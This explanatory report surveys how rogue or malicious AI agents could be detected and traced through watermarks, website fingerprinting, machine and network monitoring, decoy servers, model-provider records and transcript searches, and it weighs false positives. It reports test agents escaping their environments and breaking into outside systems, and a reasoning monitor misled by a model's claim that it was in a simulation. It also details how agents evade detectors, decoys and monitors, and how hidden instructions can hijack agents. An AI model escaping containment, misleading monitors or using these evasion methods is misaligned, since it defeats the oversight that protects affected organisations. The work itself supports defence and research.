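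If a model's weights are public, its text may carry no detectable watermark. The program that picks each word adds the watermark, and *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that people who download the weights control that program and can leave the watermark out. Developers can instead try to train a pattern into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods then available did not withstand common changes to the model, such as further training. Newer methods last longer. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark was still detectable in 60% to 66% of texts after 1,000 steps of ordinary further training, compared with 17% to 39% for two older methods.

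Even a permanent watermark would be identical in every downloaded copy of a model's weights, so it would show which model wrote the text but not who was running it. The self-replicating agents described earlier, which are the strongest candidates for a hunt, would most likely use public weights. A watermark would therefore lead at best to a model with a very large number of innocent users.

### Moltbook

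The social network Moltbook shows how hard it is to identify the actor behind a post. It opened in January 2026 for AI agents, and people were only supposed to watch. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only about 17,000 people operated the more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A security flaw also let people post directly under any agent's name.

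An AI-text detector would have helped little here, because a model could have written a manifesto on its own schedule or because its owner had just told it to. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. OpenClaw agents wake up at set intervals, on Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Repeated instructions from a person would disturb that rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

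Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous account. Li also searched the posts for promotional phrases and similar cues, and found no significant connection between these and the timing of posts. The search was crude and relied on set patterns, but its results do not support the idea that a post's content shows who prompted it.

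The percentages are uncertain. Li had no posts of known origin to check them against, and 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify. An agent can also post irregularly for technical reasons, or because it finds little to respond to. Li's main check used an outage after which operators had to log their agents in again. In most of the paper, Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first and takes this as confirmation, but in one passage Li writes that the scheduled agents returned before the people. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Another Moltbook study, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), did not verify that all the accounts it examined were non-human.

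### Patterns across many accounts

Investigators can also compare accounts, which produced Li's most convincing result. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on a single day. These made up about 32% of the comments in the main sample. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. This pattern is hard to explain without a common script or operator. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated wording could easily have missed the connection.

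He and Govindan found similar links between AI-written websites. Eighteen sites about recipes, homes and lifestyle used the same advertising account, so the same party collected the money. They had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 sites ran identical code and linked to customers of a Russian network that sells better search rankings. A single recipe would not have revealed these links. The advertising account is also a better lead than a watermark because it points to whoever receives the money.

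This kind of evidence exposes an operation without showing that an AI agent runs it. A simple script or a group of people working to a schedule can also post every 12 seconds. Shared ownership is often innocent too. Of 85 groups of sites that He and Govindan linked through advertising or sales accounts, 24 included sites whose text was not mainly AI-written. Operators can also change their timing. The four Moltbook accounts moved from 12-second gaps to almost simultaneous comments before they stopped posting, so a detector tuned to the old interval would have missed the later comments.

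The method also needs a large volume of content, so it suits spam, fake reviews and propaganda, where the operator wants to be seen many times. A replicator that runs on a few TV boxes and guesses passwords may never post anything publicly, so investigators would have to recognise it from its connections and behaviour.

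## Can a website tell an agent from a person or an ordinary bot?

In published tests, a website can usually tell an agent from a person if the researchers had already recorded the same agent and nobody had tried hard to disguise it. The method is fingerprinting, which identifies software by technical traits of its connection, browser or behaviour. It works even on agents that publish nothing, since they still have to connect to the site. It can also separate agents from ordinary bots, which follow a fixed script without a language model choosing the steps, though with less certainty.

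### What the server sees

Suppose the café's agent opens the coffee supplier's price page in a browser. The supplier's server receives information about the visitor in stages, some of it before sending any of the page.

A website can start with the visitor's network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from and who runs that network. An agent in a data centre stands out because few people browse from one. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that 88% of the addresses used by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent belonged to data centres. But the cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, connected through 35 and 34 different networks respectively. Their operators route traffic through residential proxies, relays that make it appear to come from household connections. An agent running on its owner's laptop has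 the owner's address.

Browser and server then agree on how to encrypt the connection. The browser's opening message lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list and its order serve as a fingerprint because they vary between programs. ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint was unique among the tools in the French study. Agents running on the researchers' own computers mostly had the same fingerprint as ordinary Chrome because they used Chrome or a closely related browser. The fingerprint can also depend more on the computer than on the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the order of the methods split six agents into two groups, probably by the kind of machine each ran on.

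A browser sends headers with each request, short lines that give its name and version, its preferred languages and the purpose of the request. Agents' headers sometimes contradict each other. In 93% of requests from an agent called AutoGen, two headers indicated different browsers. In 89% of requests from Browser Use, the headers describing origin and purpose broke the rules that normal browsers follow. For example, a request for a picture inside a page would break these rules if a header indicated that no page had led to it.

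Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. If a company runs its agent on many identical virtual computers, they all have the same traits. ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores in both the French study and *FP-Agent*, a separate Californian study by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026). This clue can disappear when an agent runs on a person's own computer. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome on the same Mac, and all three had the same browser fingerprint because it was essentially the Mac's.

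Behaviour takes longest to collect. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum, with 1,000 runs per agent. The students moved the mouse in a continuous track, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Agents also scrolled in jumps. Some pasted whole texts, and those that pressed keys averaged about ten milliseconds or less between keystrokes, far less than any student. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

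Such habits can change with the next update. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI's agent entered text character by character in Kang and colleagues' tests. The two teams may have tested slightly different products, but a website's operator would face the same problem, because they can't know in advance which version will visit.

The French and Kang studies both measured how much each layer contributes. The percentages below show how often a classifier correctly identified a visitor from a list of known tools and people, so mistaking one agent for another counts as an error.

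| Information used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | – |
| Encrypted-connection fingerprint | 45% | 77% |
| Headers | – | 82% |
| Browser traits, including headers | 93% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 86% |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | – | 100% |
| All layers in the study | 99% | 100% |

The results at the bottom of the table are impressive but probably overstate how well the method works. Kang and colleagues ran each of six agents 30 times on their own test site, which 30 people also used. Their behavioural data included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in every run, a clue that wouldn't exist on another site. To protect their privacy, the human participants used the research team's laptop, so the connection traits recorded for people were largely those of one computer. In the French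 study, the human visitors were the researchers themselves, browsing on two Linux machines.

### When the detector knows only people and bots

Many commercial detectors sort visitors into people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) asked how such a detector would classify an agent. The team, based mainly at the Technical University of Munich, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser for tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia. Their human data came from a public collection of over 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to obtain, so they simulated 5,000 bot samples, ranging from crude programs to ones that imitate people.

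Four detectors trained only on people and bots were then tested on the Claude sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the sessions as human, a more elaborate network called a transformer 34.5%, and a method based on decision trees 30.0%. The fourth detector, also based on decision trees, classified every agent as a bot.

The researchers then retrained the detectors with agents as a third class. In 30 training runs with three types of detector, no detector missed an agent or labelled a person or bot as one. The detectors still caught every agent session when the researchers gave the agent more lifelike mouse movements, including movements replayed from real people.

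Choudhary and colleagues could find every agent using just two measurements, how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied. They could do this without using the rhythm they had expected to find in the agent's behaviour, a pause while the model works out what to do and then a burst of actions. The two measurements reflect how actions are carried out by Playwright, the program that controlled the browser for Claude. A person using a mouse produces a stream of small movements before a click, and a scroll wheel produces its own signals. Playwright triggers the click or scroll directly, so most of those signals are missing.

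The detectors therefore recognised browser-automation software, whatever was making the decisions behind it. This is useful as long as most web agents rely on such software, which Choudhary and colleagues believe they do. They acknowledge that an agent would likely escape detection if it worked the mouse and keyboard through the operating system, or acted from inside the browser as an extension.

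The detector could also mistake an ordinary script for Claude, since such a script can use Playwright too. The study doesn't show that the detector could tell them apart, because the bots in it were simulated. The 39.1% and 34.5% also depend on the simulation, because the two-class detectors learned from the simulated bots where to draw the line, and other bots might have moved it. The researchers regard these figures as independent of the simulation because the people and agents were real. They also call the fourth detector's perfect score brittle because it relied on missing mouse and scroll signals, but their own three-class detectors rely on much the same ones.

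*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, three agents and several real scripts, some of which used the same tools as the agents. Scripts and agents with the same tools had identical connection fingerprints, so only their behaviour on the page could separate them. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third. In this small test, telling people from machines was easier than telling scripts from agents. All four classifiers recognised every human visit, but two labelled 46 or 47 of the 360 script visits as agents, and another labelled seven agent visits as scripts. The best classifier made no mistakes.

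A site can also test its visitors with questions. Xu and Li reversed the CAPTCHA by writing reading-comprehension questions that a language model can answer but a simple script can't. Eight models gave 772 correct answers out of 800, while two scripts got 21 and 4 right out of 100. This might be useful to a shop that welcomes agents but not floods of scripted orders. But passing the test only shows that a model helped answer the questions, and the visitor could switch to a script straight afterwards.

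### Nine defended websites

Recognising an agent in recorded data is easier than blocking it when it visits. Fayolle and colleagues set up nine websites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, and sent six agents to fill in a short form on them. The simplest defence was a robots.txt file, which is only a request for bots to stay away. Other defences blocked visitors whose browser name was on a list, required a CAPTCHA or made the visitor's computer do a calculation. Several used free tools from Cloudflare, which provides services to about a fifth of all websites.

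| Visitor | Sites passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Researchers using a browser | 9 |
| OpenClaw | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 9 or 7, depending on the model |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7 |
| Browser Use on the researchers' computers | 7 |
| Browser Use in the cloud | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| Browser Use in the cloud, stealth mode | 4 |
| Skyvern | 6 |
| Crawl4AI | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | 4 |
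| Ordinary browser-automation programs | 5 |

One CAPTCHA stopped most of the agents because they had to operate it as well as understand it. Claude for Chrome, running on Opus 4.5, found the right spot but failed to click on it. Cloudflare's free bot filter let through even the most basic download programs, because it blocked only traffic from known data centres and the researchers were connecting from a university. Wang and colleagues similarly found that Cloudflare's free tools fully stopped only one of their seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Neither team tested Cloudflare's paid service.

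The stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use's version sent nearly all its traffic from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, while the normal cloud version used household connections. Crawl4AI's version changed the browser's name and faked the page the visitor had come from, which produced a combination of traits that real browsers rarely have. But a second Crawl4AI stealth mode passed six sites, one more than the undisguised version. The agents in the table were all available products or open-source tools, and a determined opponent can evade detection better. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaded every check in their own benchmark, though the timing between its actions remained a possible signal.

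Fayolle and colleagues could still tell the agents apart afterwards, including those that had passed every defence. Their combined classifier reached 99.3% accuracy without using any mouse or typing data. The defences blocked agents poorly by comparison, partly because websites choose to let some doubtful visitors through rather than lose customers. The classifier also had an advantage because it had been trained on visits by each of these agents, from the same machines or cloud services, and a website can't count on having such examples.

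### Which agent, and which model?

For an investigator, knowing which agent is visiting would be more useful than knowing only that the visitor is an agent. Wang and colleagues' classifier labelled each visitor as a person or one of seven agents. Its performance was measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser traits alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1 with both.

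These scores fell when the classifier faced an unfamiliar task. After training on shopping and forum posts, it scored only 0.63 on flight bookings using behaviour alone. Adding browser traits brought the score back up to 0.97. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best combined performance. In Kang and colleagues' study, the combined score had passed 0.6 after three requests, which is far better than guessing but would still misidentify many visitors. An agent that checks one price and leaves may not produce enough activity for a website to identify it.

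Behaviour can even reveal which model an agent uses. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, all through the same harness. A program on each page recorded their clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and timing. Across the four task sets, a classifier trained on these records achieved F1 scores for individual models ranging from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. Timing was the main clue, since models differ in how long they take before each action. Adding random delays hid much of this timing signal, but retraining the classifier on delayed sessions largely restored its performance.

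The classifier works only on harnesses it was trained on. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it on one harness and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The study also assumed that the website had already identified its visitor as an agent, so it doesn't help with detecting agents in the first place.

The model's name, like a watermark, would help investigators trace an account only if the weights aren't public. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could also identify the model behind a harmless agent, then hijack the agent with hidden instructions known to work on that model.

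### What a hunter could use

Anyone hunting a rogue agent would face an agent nobody has recorded before, a case these studies mostly leave out. Wang and colleagues' classifier has no category for unknown agents, so it must label every visitor as either a person or one of seven known agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect that a model was new. It did somewhat better than chance for most models, but worse than chance for one model on three of the four task sets. A rogue agent that had written itself a new harness would be an even harder case. If it used common browser-automation software, the Munich detectors might still catch it, because they respond to that software rather than to a particular agent.

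The human samples are also small, given that mistakes can do serious harm. All 24 human visits in Xu and Li's final test came from four people. Even with 24 different people, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues' students were all undergraduates at one university. Someone who navigates by keyboard and lets a password manager fill in forms would produce no mouse track and few keystrokes, roughly as several of the agents did.

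None of the studies that reported near-perfect results tested a detector against an opponent who watched it and adapted. Choudhary and colleagues came closest by replaying mouse movements, but the agent still worked through Playwright. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person on every layer at once would be expensive, but leave testing this to future work. The operator of a criminal agent might have reason to pay for such a disguise, though a company that sells a shopping assistant may not.

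A website also can observe an agent only during a visit. Afterwards it has only a record of the session and a network address, which may belong to a residential proxy. Tracing the address used by Browser Use's cloud version would often have led to a household connection, while the agent's browser was running in a data centre. A fingerprint usually identifies a product rather than one copy of it. Wang and colleagues put the number of Claude for Chrome users at six million, so a perfect match with that extension would narrow the search only to those six million people. If a fingerprint was unusual, websites that shared their records might link several visits to one operator.

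Many dangerous agents would never open a web page in a browser. The mouse and browser checks depend on a program in the page, which doesn't run if a visitor only downloads files, so the traditional crawlers in Kang and colleagues' study produced no behavioural data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran commands on its servers, and Anthropic's test agent spread through an open debugging connection. Scroll-wheel data wouldn't have exposed them. Network addresses and connection fingerprints might still have helped, but they gave the weakest results when used alone.

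### Recognising an agent and recognising its intent

Even if a website could label every agent correctly, the label wouldn't show which agents were malicious. It would apply to the café's agent when it logs in to order coffee, and also to a criminal's agent when it logs in with a stolen password. Both might use the same browser, harness and model, and both pointers would jump straight to the login button. Wang and colleagues say they aim to detect browsing agents regardless of intent. Fayolle and colleagues mention booking a train ticket as a legitimate task that a website may want to allow. A malicious agent would also pass Xu and Li's reading test, since it has a language model to answer with.

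A hijacked agent keeps the same browser, screen size and typing speed. Only its actions change, and the ones that reveal the hijacking may happen on a different website from the one that examined the agent.

Websites can judge a visitor's conduct to some extent. Trying a thousand passwords, buying up every ticket or opening records the visitor has no business with is equally suspicious whether the visitor is an agent, a person or a simple script. Knowing that it is an agent mainly helps the site respond. If the fingerprint matches a hosted product, the site can report the session to the company behind it. Some agents, including ChatGPT Agent, sign their requests, which makes this easier.

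The detectors suit websites because a website can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. If it mistakes a customer for an agent, it can show a CAPTCHA, which takes the customer a few seconds. It can also refuse all agents without deciding which are hostile. A hunter who erases an agent by mistake can't undo the error so easily.

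## Can an agent be found on the machine, network or model service it uses?

Three parties may be able to follow an agent for longer than a website can: the operator of the machine that runs its harness, the operator of the network that carries its traffic and, for a hosted agent, the company that runs its model. All three can find agents that use familiar software and make little effort to hide. An agent that runs a public model on its own hardware has no model company watching it and leaves fewer traces elsewhere.

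### On the machine

The owner of a computer, or an employer that manages it, can list its running programs, their connections and their files. Canale and Soulis relied on this access in their tests on office computers, where they looked for any program that used a language model in a loop with tools, from commercial products to home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

An agent can leave six kinds of evidence on a Windows computer: the software's name and publisher, how it runs and what programs it starts, its network connections, installation records, configuration files, and a history of past use. Claude Code left all six on the researchers' machine. A short Python script that behaved similarly left only two, a connection to Anthropic and the launch of a shell (the program that carries out typed commands), and otherwise looked like any other Python program.

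Canale and Soulis's detector looks mainly for a program that is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell, because the connection alone could belong to a simple chat program and developers' tools routinely start shells. They compared the detector with simpler rules, including one that flagged any program with both an encrypted web connection and a shell.

| Test program | Simple rule | Canale and Soulis's detector |
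|---|---|---|
| Agent using Anthropic's service and a shell | Caught | Caught |
| The same program connected to a software library instead | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged |
| Ordinary installation of a software package | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged |
| Agent that operates a browser and starts no shell | Missed | Caught |
| Agent using a simulated model on the same computer | Missed | Caught |
| Agent reaching its model through an unlisted relay | Caught | Missed |
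| Agent that ran for five seconds, before the scan | Missed | Missed |
| Agent inside a virtual machine | Missed | Missed |

In the main test of 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs, the simple rule caught ten agents and wrongly flagged four harmless programs. On the researchers' computer, it also flagged a code editor and part of Windows itself. Their detector did much better, but with only 12 agents, even a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of 74%. The researchers had also changed two of the detector's rules after seeing how earlier versions performed on the same test.

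Agents can avoid starting a shell by doing work such as editing files or sending web requests inside their own process. The detector caught the browser agent in the table because Anthropic reserves a range of network addresses for its models, so a connection to that range was enough to flag it. OpenAI and several other companies use addresses that they share with unrelated websites. To recognise those connections, the detector has to check the computer's list of recently looked-up domain names. OpenAI's name stayed on that list for at most a minute and the others for up to five minutes, but the detector normally runs once an hour. Even if the name were still on the list, a connection to a shared address would not have been enough to flag an agent without a shell.

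Agents that work in short bursts are also easy to miss. Canale and Soulis scanned for one agent 40 times at random moments while it called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. They detected it 15 times. An hourly scan would usually miss the café's agent, which might need only a minute each morning. Continuously recording connections and new processes should catch more of these agents, but the researchers didn't test this.

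They designed the detector for employees who have no reason to hide, and they acknowledge that a determined person with administrator rights can defeat it. A rogue agent with those rights could switch it off. A hunter would also have to install the detector on the machine. An employer can do this on its own laptops, but the TV boxes that a replicator might use belong to millions of different people.

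### On the network

A company's network staff or an internet provider can observe many machines at once without installing anything on them. They can record which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange. Encryption hides the instructions, the model's replies and any commands. The server's name used to be sent unencrypted at the start of a connection, but a standard published in March 2026 allows browsers and other programs to encrypt that too. A separate name lookup may still reveal the name, as may the server's address, unless many websites share that address.

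A machine's connection to a model service also doesn't show which program made it. An approved assistant and a criminal's script on the same laptop can connect to the same address. A relay with an innocent-looking name can hide the model service altogether.

Encrypted traffic still has a pattern, because models usually send their replies in small pieces whose size and timing vary. Canale and Soulis describe a study that used these patterns to identify which agent produced the traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. In a larger benchmark, classifiers identified the model with an average accuracy of 97.7% across models. To use these methods, an observer must record traffic along its route and train a classifier on known agents or services. The classifier gives a probability and does not identify the program or user responsible. Similar methods can infer what people discuss with chatbots, so an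 internet provider that used them on all its customers would intrude on many private conversations.

These methods depend on traffic between an agent and a remote model. If the model runs on the same computer as the agent, that traffic never reaches the network. The model's weights still have to be copied to that computer, and encryption does not hide the size of a transfer, but a download of several gigabytes could also be a film or a game. It would be more suspicious if a TV box, which normally receives data, began sending gigabytes to devices in other homes. An internet provider could look for such uploads without reading their content.

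When a model is split across several devices, they have to exchange intermediate results for every token. At the speed of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, this would produce a burst of data about every two and a half seconds while the model was writing. The internet provider would see none of this traffic if all the boxes were in one building, but if they were in different homes, it might notice the same group of households exchanging data day and night. The traffic studies that Canale and Soulis review cover commercial AI services, so they don't show how reliably anyone could recognise this pattern.

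### Decoy servers

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks valuable to an intruder and records what the intruder does. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect almost no false alarms from honeypots, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. But most intruders are ordinary scanning programs, so defenders need a further test to pick out AI agents.

Palisade Research, which ran the copying experiment described earlier, used two such tests on a decoy server. It displayed instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore, and it measured how quickly the visitor responded, since people type more slowly than agents. By December 2025, the server had recorded 16.6 million interactions, according to Palisade's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Fourteen passed the first test and were counted as potential agents, and three of those also passed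 the second. The 14 came from only seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the total had passed 21 million by early 2026, with no change in either agent count.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. That was reasonable at the time, but the decoy mostly attracted untargeted scans and couldn't detect a person using AI for help. The count may also have stalled because newer agents didn't react to the decoy, as developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions planted by strangers. The figures also predate the incidents of summer 2026.

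*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of decoy that doesn't rely on the agent obeying planted instructions. The decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords for electrical substations, but the agent must first meet two requirements. It has to state which model it uses in order to connect, and then write some text, such as a description of the change it wants to make. A classifier can learn to recognize each model's habits of wording in that text.

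The decoys also test the harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model reads them, so an agent that tries to log in with a masked version of the decoy's password must be using one of these. The decoy can also respond very slowly and record when the agent gives up, which reveals the harness's time limit.

In tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time, depending on the decoy. In a separate test with four harnesses, it was right in 92% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give false names, the names they gave were no longer reliable, but their writing still provided useful clues. The researchers tested their own agents, chosen from a known list, and real attackers may be harder to identify. Like a browser fingerprint, the result identifies a type of software rather than a machine or person, but it could help investigators link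 attacks on different victims.

Attackers can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified publicly available honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when they did not.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near the things a rogue agent would need, including clusters of graphics processors, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company could also plant fake weight files that set off an alarm when anything reads or moves them. Decoys seem to be one of the better ways to catch an escape early, because the alarm doesn't depend on recognising an AI. But they work only if the agent interacts with one, and investigators would still have to find out whether a person was directing the agent, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

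### At the model provider

For a hosted agent, the model company can have the most revealing records, because every instruction to the model and every reply passes through its servers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads on misuse from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks.

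Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much of an operation these records can reveal. In one case, investigators traced a suspected Russian espionage group's work from its target lists to its sorting of stolen data, and identified more than 20 organisations it had targeted. A targeted ministry might have seen only a fake email or an unusual login. The group also used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until none of them detected it. Records of an agent's instructions are therefore likely to be more useful against such a group than a search of victims' computers for known malware.

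An account doesn't always belong to the person using it. Anthropic found that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group had stolen a company's AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account details alone would have identified the company whose keys were stolen rather than the attackers.

Attackers can also divide their work among several providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign that used DeepSeek's model for scouting and Claude for the more difficult steps. Each provider may see only requests that look harmless on their own. The researchers propose an international exchange where model and cloud companies would combine their evidence, but a model running on the attacker's own hardware would have no provider to contribute any.

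### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for escaped test runs shows that detection can be hard even for a company with full records. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' written reasoning and actions, and could search them without anyone else's permission. The search began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations could be contacted, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

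To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. In August, staff collecting material for METR found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The first search had found three of the four incidents now known. A better test for suspicious behaviour would not have caught the fourth, because the search never examined those transcripts.

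Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This makes it much less likely that many similar incidents remain hidden, but it doesn't establish the search's recall. The search found all four known cases, but at 95% confidence its true recall could still be as low as about 47%, even if those cases are a fair sample of all incidents. They may not be, because earlier searches were able to find them. An escape that left no recognisable address in its transcript, or one that Claude misjudged, could have gone unnoticed again. METR's independent investigation may provide a better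 check, since it has access to a wide range of transcripts.

One type of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, one of the three incidents disclosed in July. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation, so the monitor would have classified the break-in as harmless. Even with a complete record, an investigator who relies on the agent's own explanation can be misled.

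Anthropic started looking for the incidents only after a competitor's announcement. In a letter to the company published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that nothing in its response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's newer monitors may catch such incidents in future tests. Someone hunting agents on the open internet would have neither those monitors nor the transcripts, and would find it even harder to estimate how many agents the search had missed.

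### Agents without a provider

If a self-hosted agent runs on a rented server, investigators can turn to the hosting company instead of a model provider. The company has account and payment details, though these may be false or stolen. It can also measure how much data, electricity and chip time the server uses. But it may not be able to tell which programs are running, because customers usually work inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. In Canale and Soulis's test on a laptop, no detector outside the virtual machine could find the agent inside it.

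Heavy use of graphics processors is weak evidence of a rogue agent. It might suggest that a customer is running a large model, but customers rent these chips to do that, and a business answering its own customers' questions with a public model could produce much the same load. Low use doesn't rule an agent out either, since the café's agent would need its model for only a few minutes a day.

A sudden change in use would be a better clue. If an account that has hosted a small shop's website for years suddenly rents eight graphics processors, somebody has probably stolen the password. The intruder could be an agent or a person mining cryptocurrency, but the hosting company would have good reason to contact the customer either way. An agent that opened its own account and increased its use gradually would be harder to notice.

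Power use would help even less in finding agents on household devices. A TV box draws so little electricity that running it day and night would hardly show on the bill. Its owner might notice that it was hot or slow, but probably wouldn't suspect an AI agent.

Hosting companies may be more useful once someone else has found a lead. If a victim or a decoy operator reports the time of an attack and the network address it came from, the company can check which customer was using that address. This could lead to the agent's server, or only to a hijacked machine that passed on its traffic. Any copies of the agent at other companies would still have to be found.

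## How many legitimate services would be hit by mistake?

A hunt that scanned every AI agent on the internet would probably hit far more harmless agents than hostile ones, even if its detector was right 99% of the time. Harmless agents are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them would produce more false flags than there are hostile agents. Earlier defensive operations against malware and piracy have also hurt millions of bystanders, sometimes because the defenders' own tool failed.

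### Who would be exposed

Many legitimate services do things that an attacker also does.

| Service | Normal work | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Logs in to its user's accounts from a data centre | A thief with a stolen password |
| Shopping agent | Compares prices and fills in order forms | A program that buys up scarce goods |
| Coding agent | Opens a shell, downloads software and runs it | An intruder installing tools |
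| Search crawler | Requests thousands of pages | A program copying the whole site |
| Uptime monitor | Requests the same page every minute, day and night | A simple automated attack |
| Accessibility checker | Examines pages without a mouse or keyboard | A bot pretending to be a visitor |
| Security scanner | Looks for known weaknesses in servers | An intruder doing the same |

Fayolle and colleagues count search indexers, uptime monitors and accessibility checkers among the bots with a legitimate purpose. These are often ordinary bots with no language model, so a perfect agent detector would not flag them, but some detectors confuse scripts with agents. The owner of an erased uptime monitor might not notice the loss until the next outage triggered no alarm.

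Personal assistants are increasingly using the pages that websites guard most closely. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection. Monthly AI traffic to login pages on its customers' sites rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026.

Automated programs may already send more web requests than people do, though estimates differ widely. According to Antena 3's *Solo 4 de cada 10 visitas a internet proceden de humanos*, Cloudflare measured 57.4% automated requests on its network. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* gives just over 53% for 2025, and DataDome found 26.5% across more than 75,000 customer sites in the year to June 2026. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic. A single crawler can send millions of requests, so these percentages don't show how many programs are behind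 the traffic.

*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites an analysis by HUMAN Security in which agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Most of the rest came from crawlers collecting training data. But traffic from these agents had grown by 7,851% in a year, to almost 80 times its earlier level, according to Fortune (2026).

DataDome's latest figures show the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) puts "AI agent" traffic at nearly 25 billion requests for the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers sent half of them. Agents working in a browser sent 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but still less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average for all "AI agent" traffic.

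A third of the September figure came from Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which became fully available only on 22 September. Each user's Muse runs in its own cloud virtual machine, and 99.3% of requests in a sample of its traffic came from cloud and similar infrastructure. About 9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Blocking data-centre visitors from such pages would now hit Muse users, though it might have been sensible when few customers came from data centres.

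### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose there are 10 million agents, of which 1,000 are hostile. Both numbers are invented, but the total is plausible, since Claude for Chrome alone has about six million users. A detector with 99% recall flags 990 of the hostile agents. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99,990 harmless agents. Only 990 of the 100,980 flagged agents are hostile, so precision is about 1%.

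Reducing the false-positive rate improves this, but the rate has to fall a very long way:

| False-positive rate | Hostile agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
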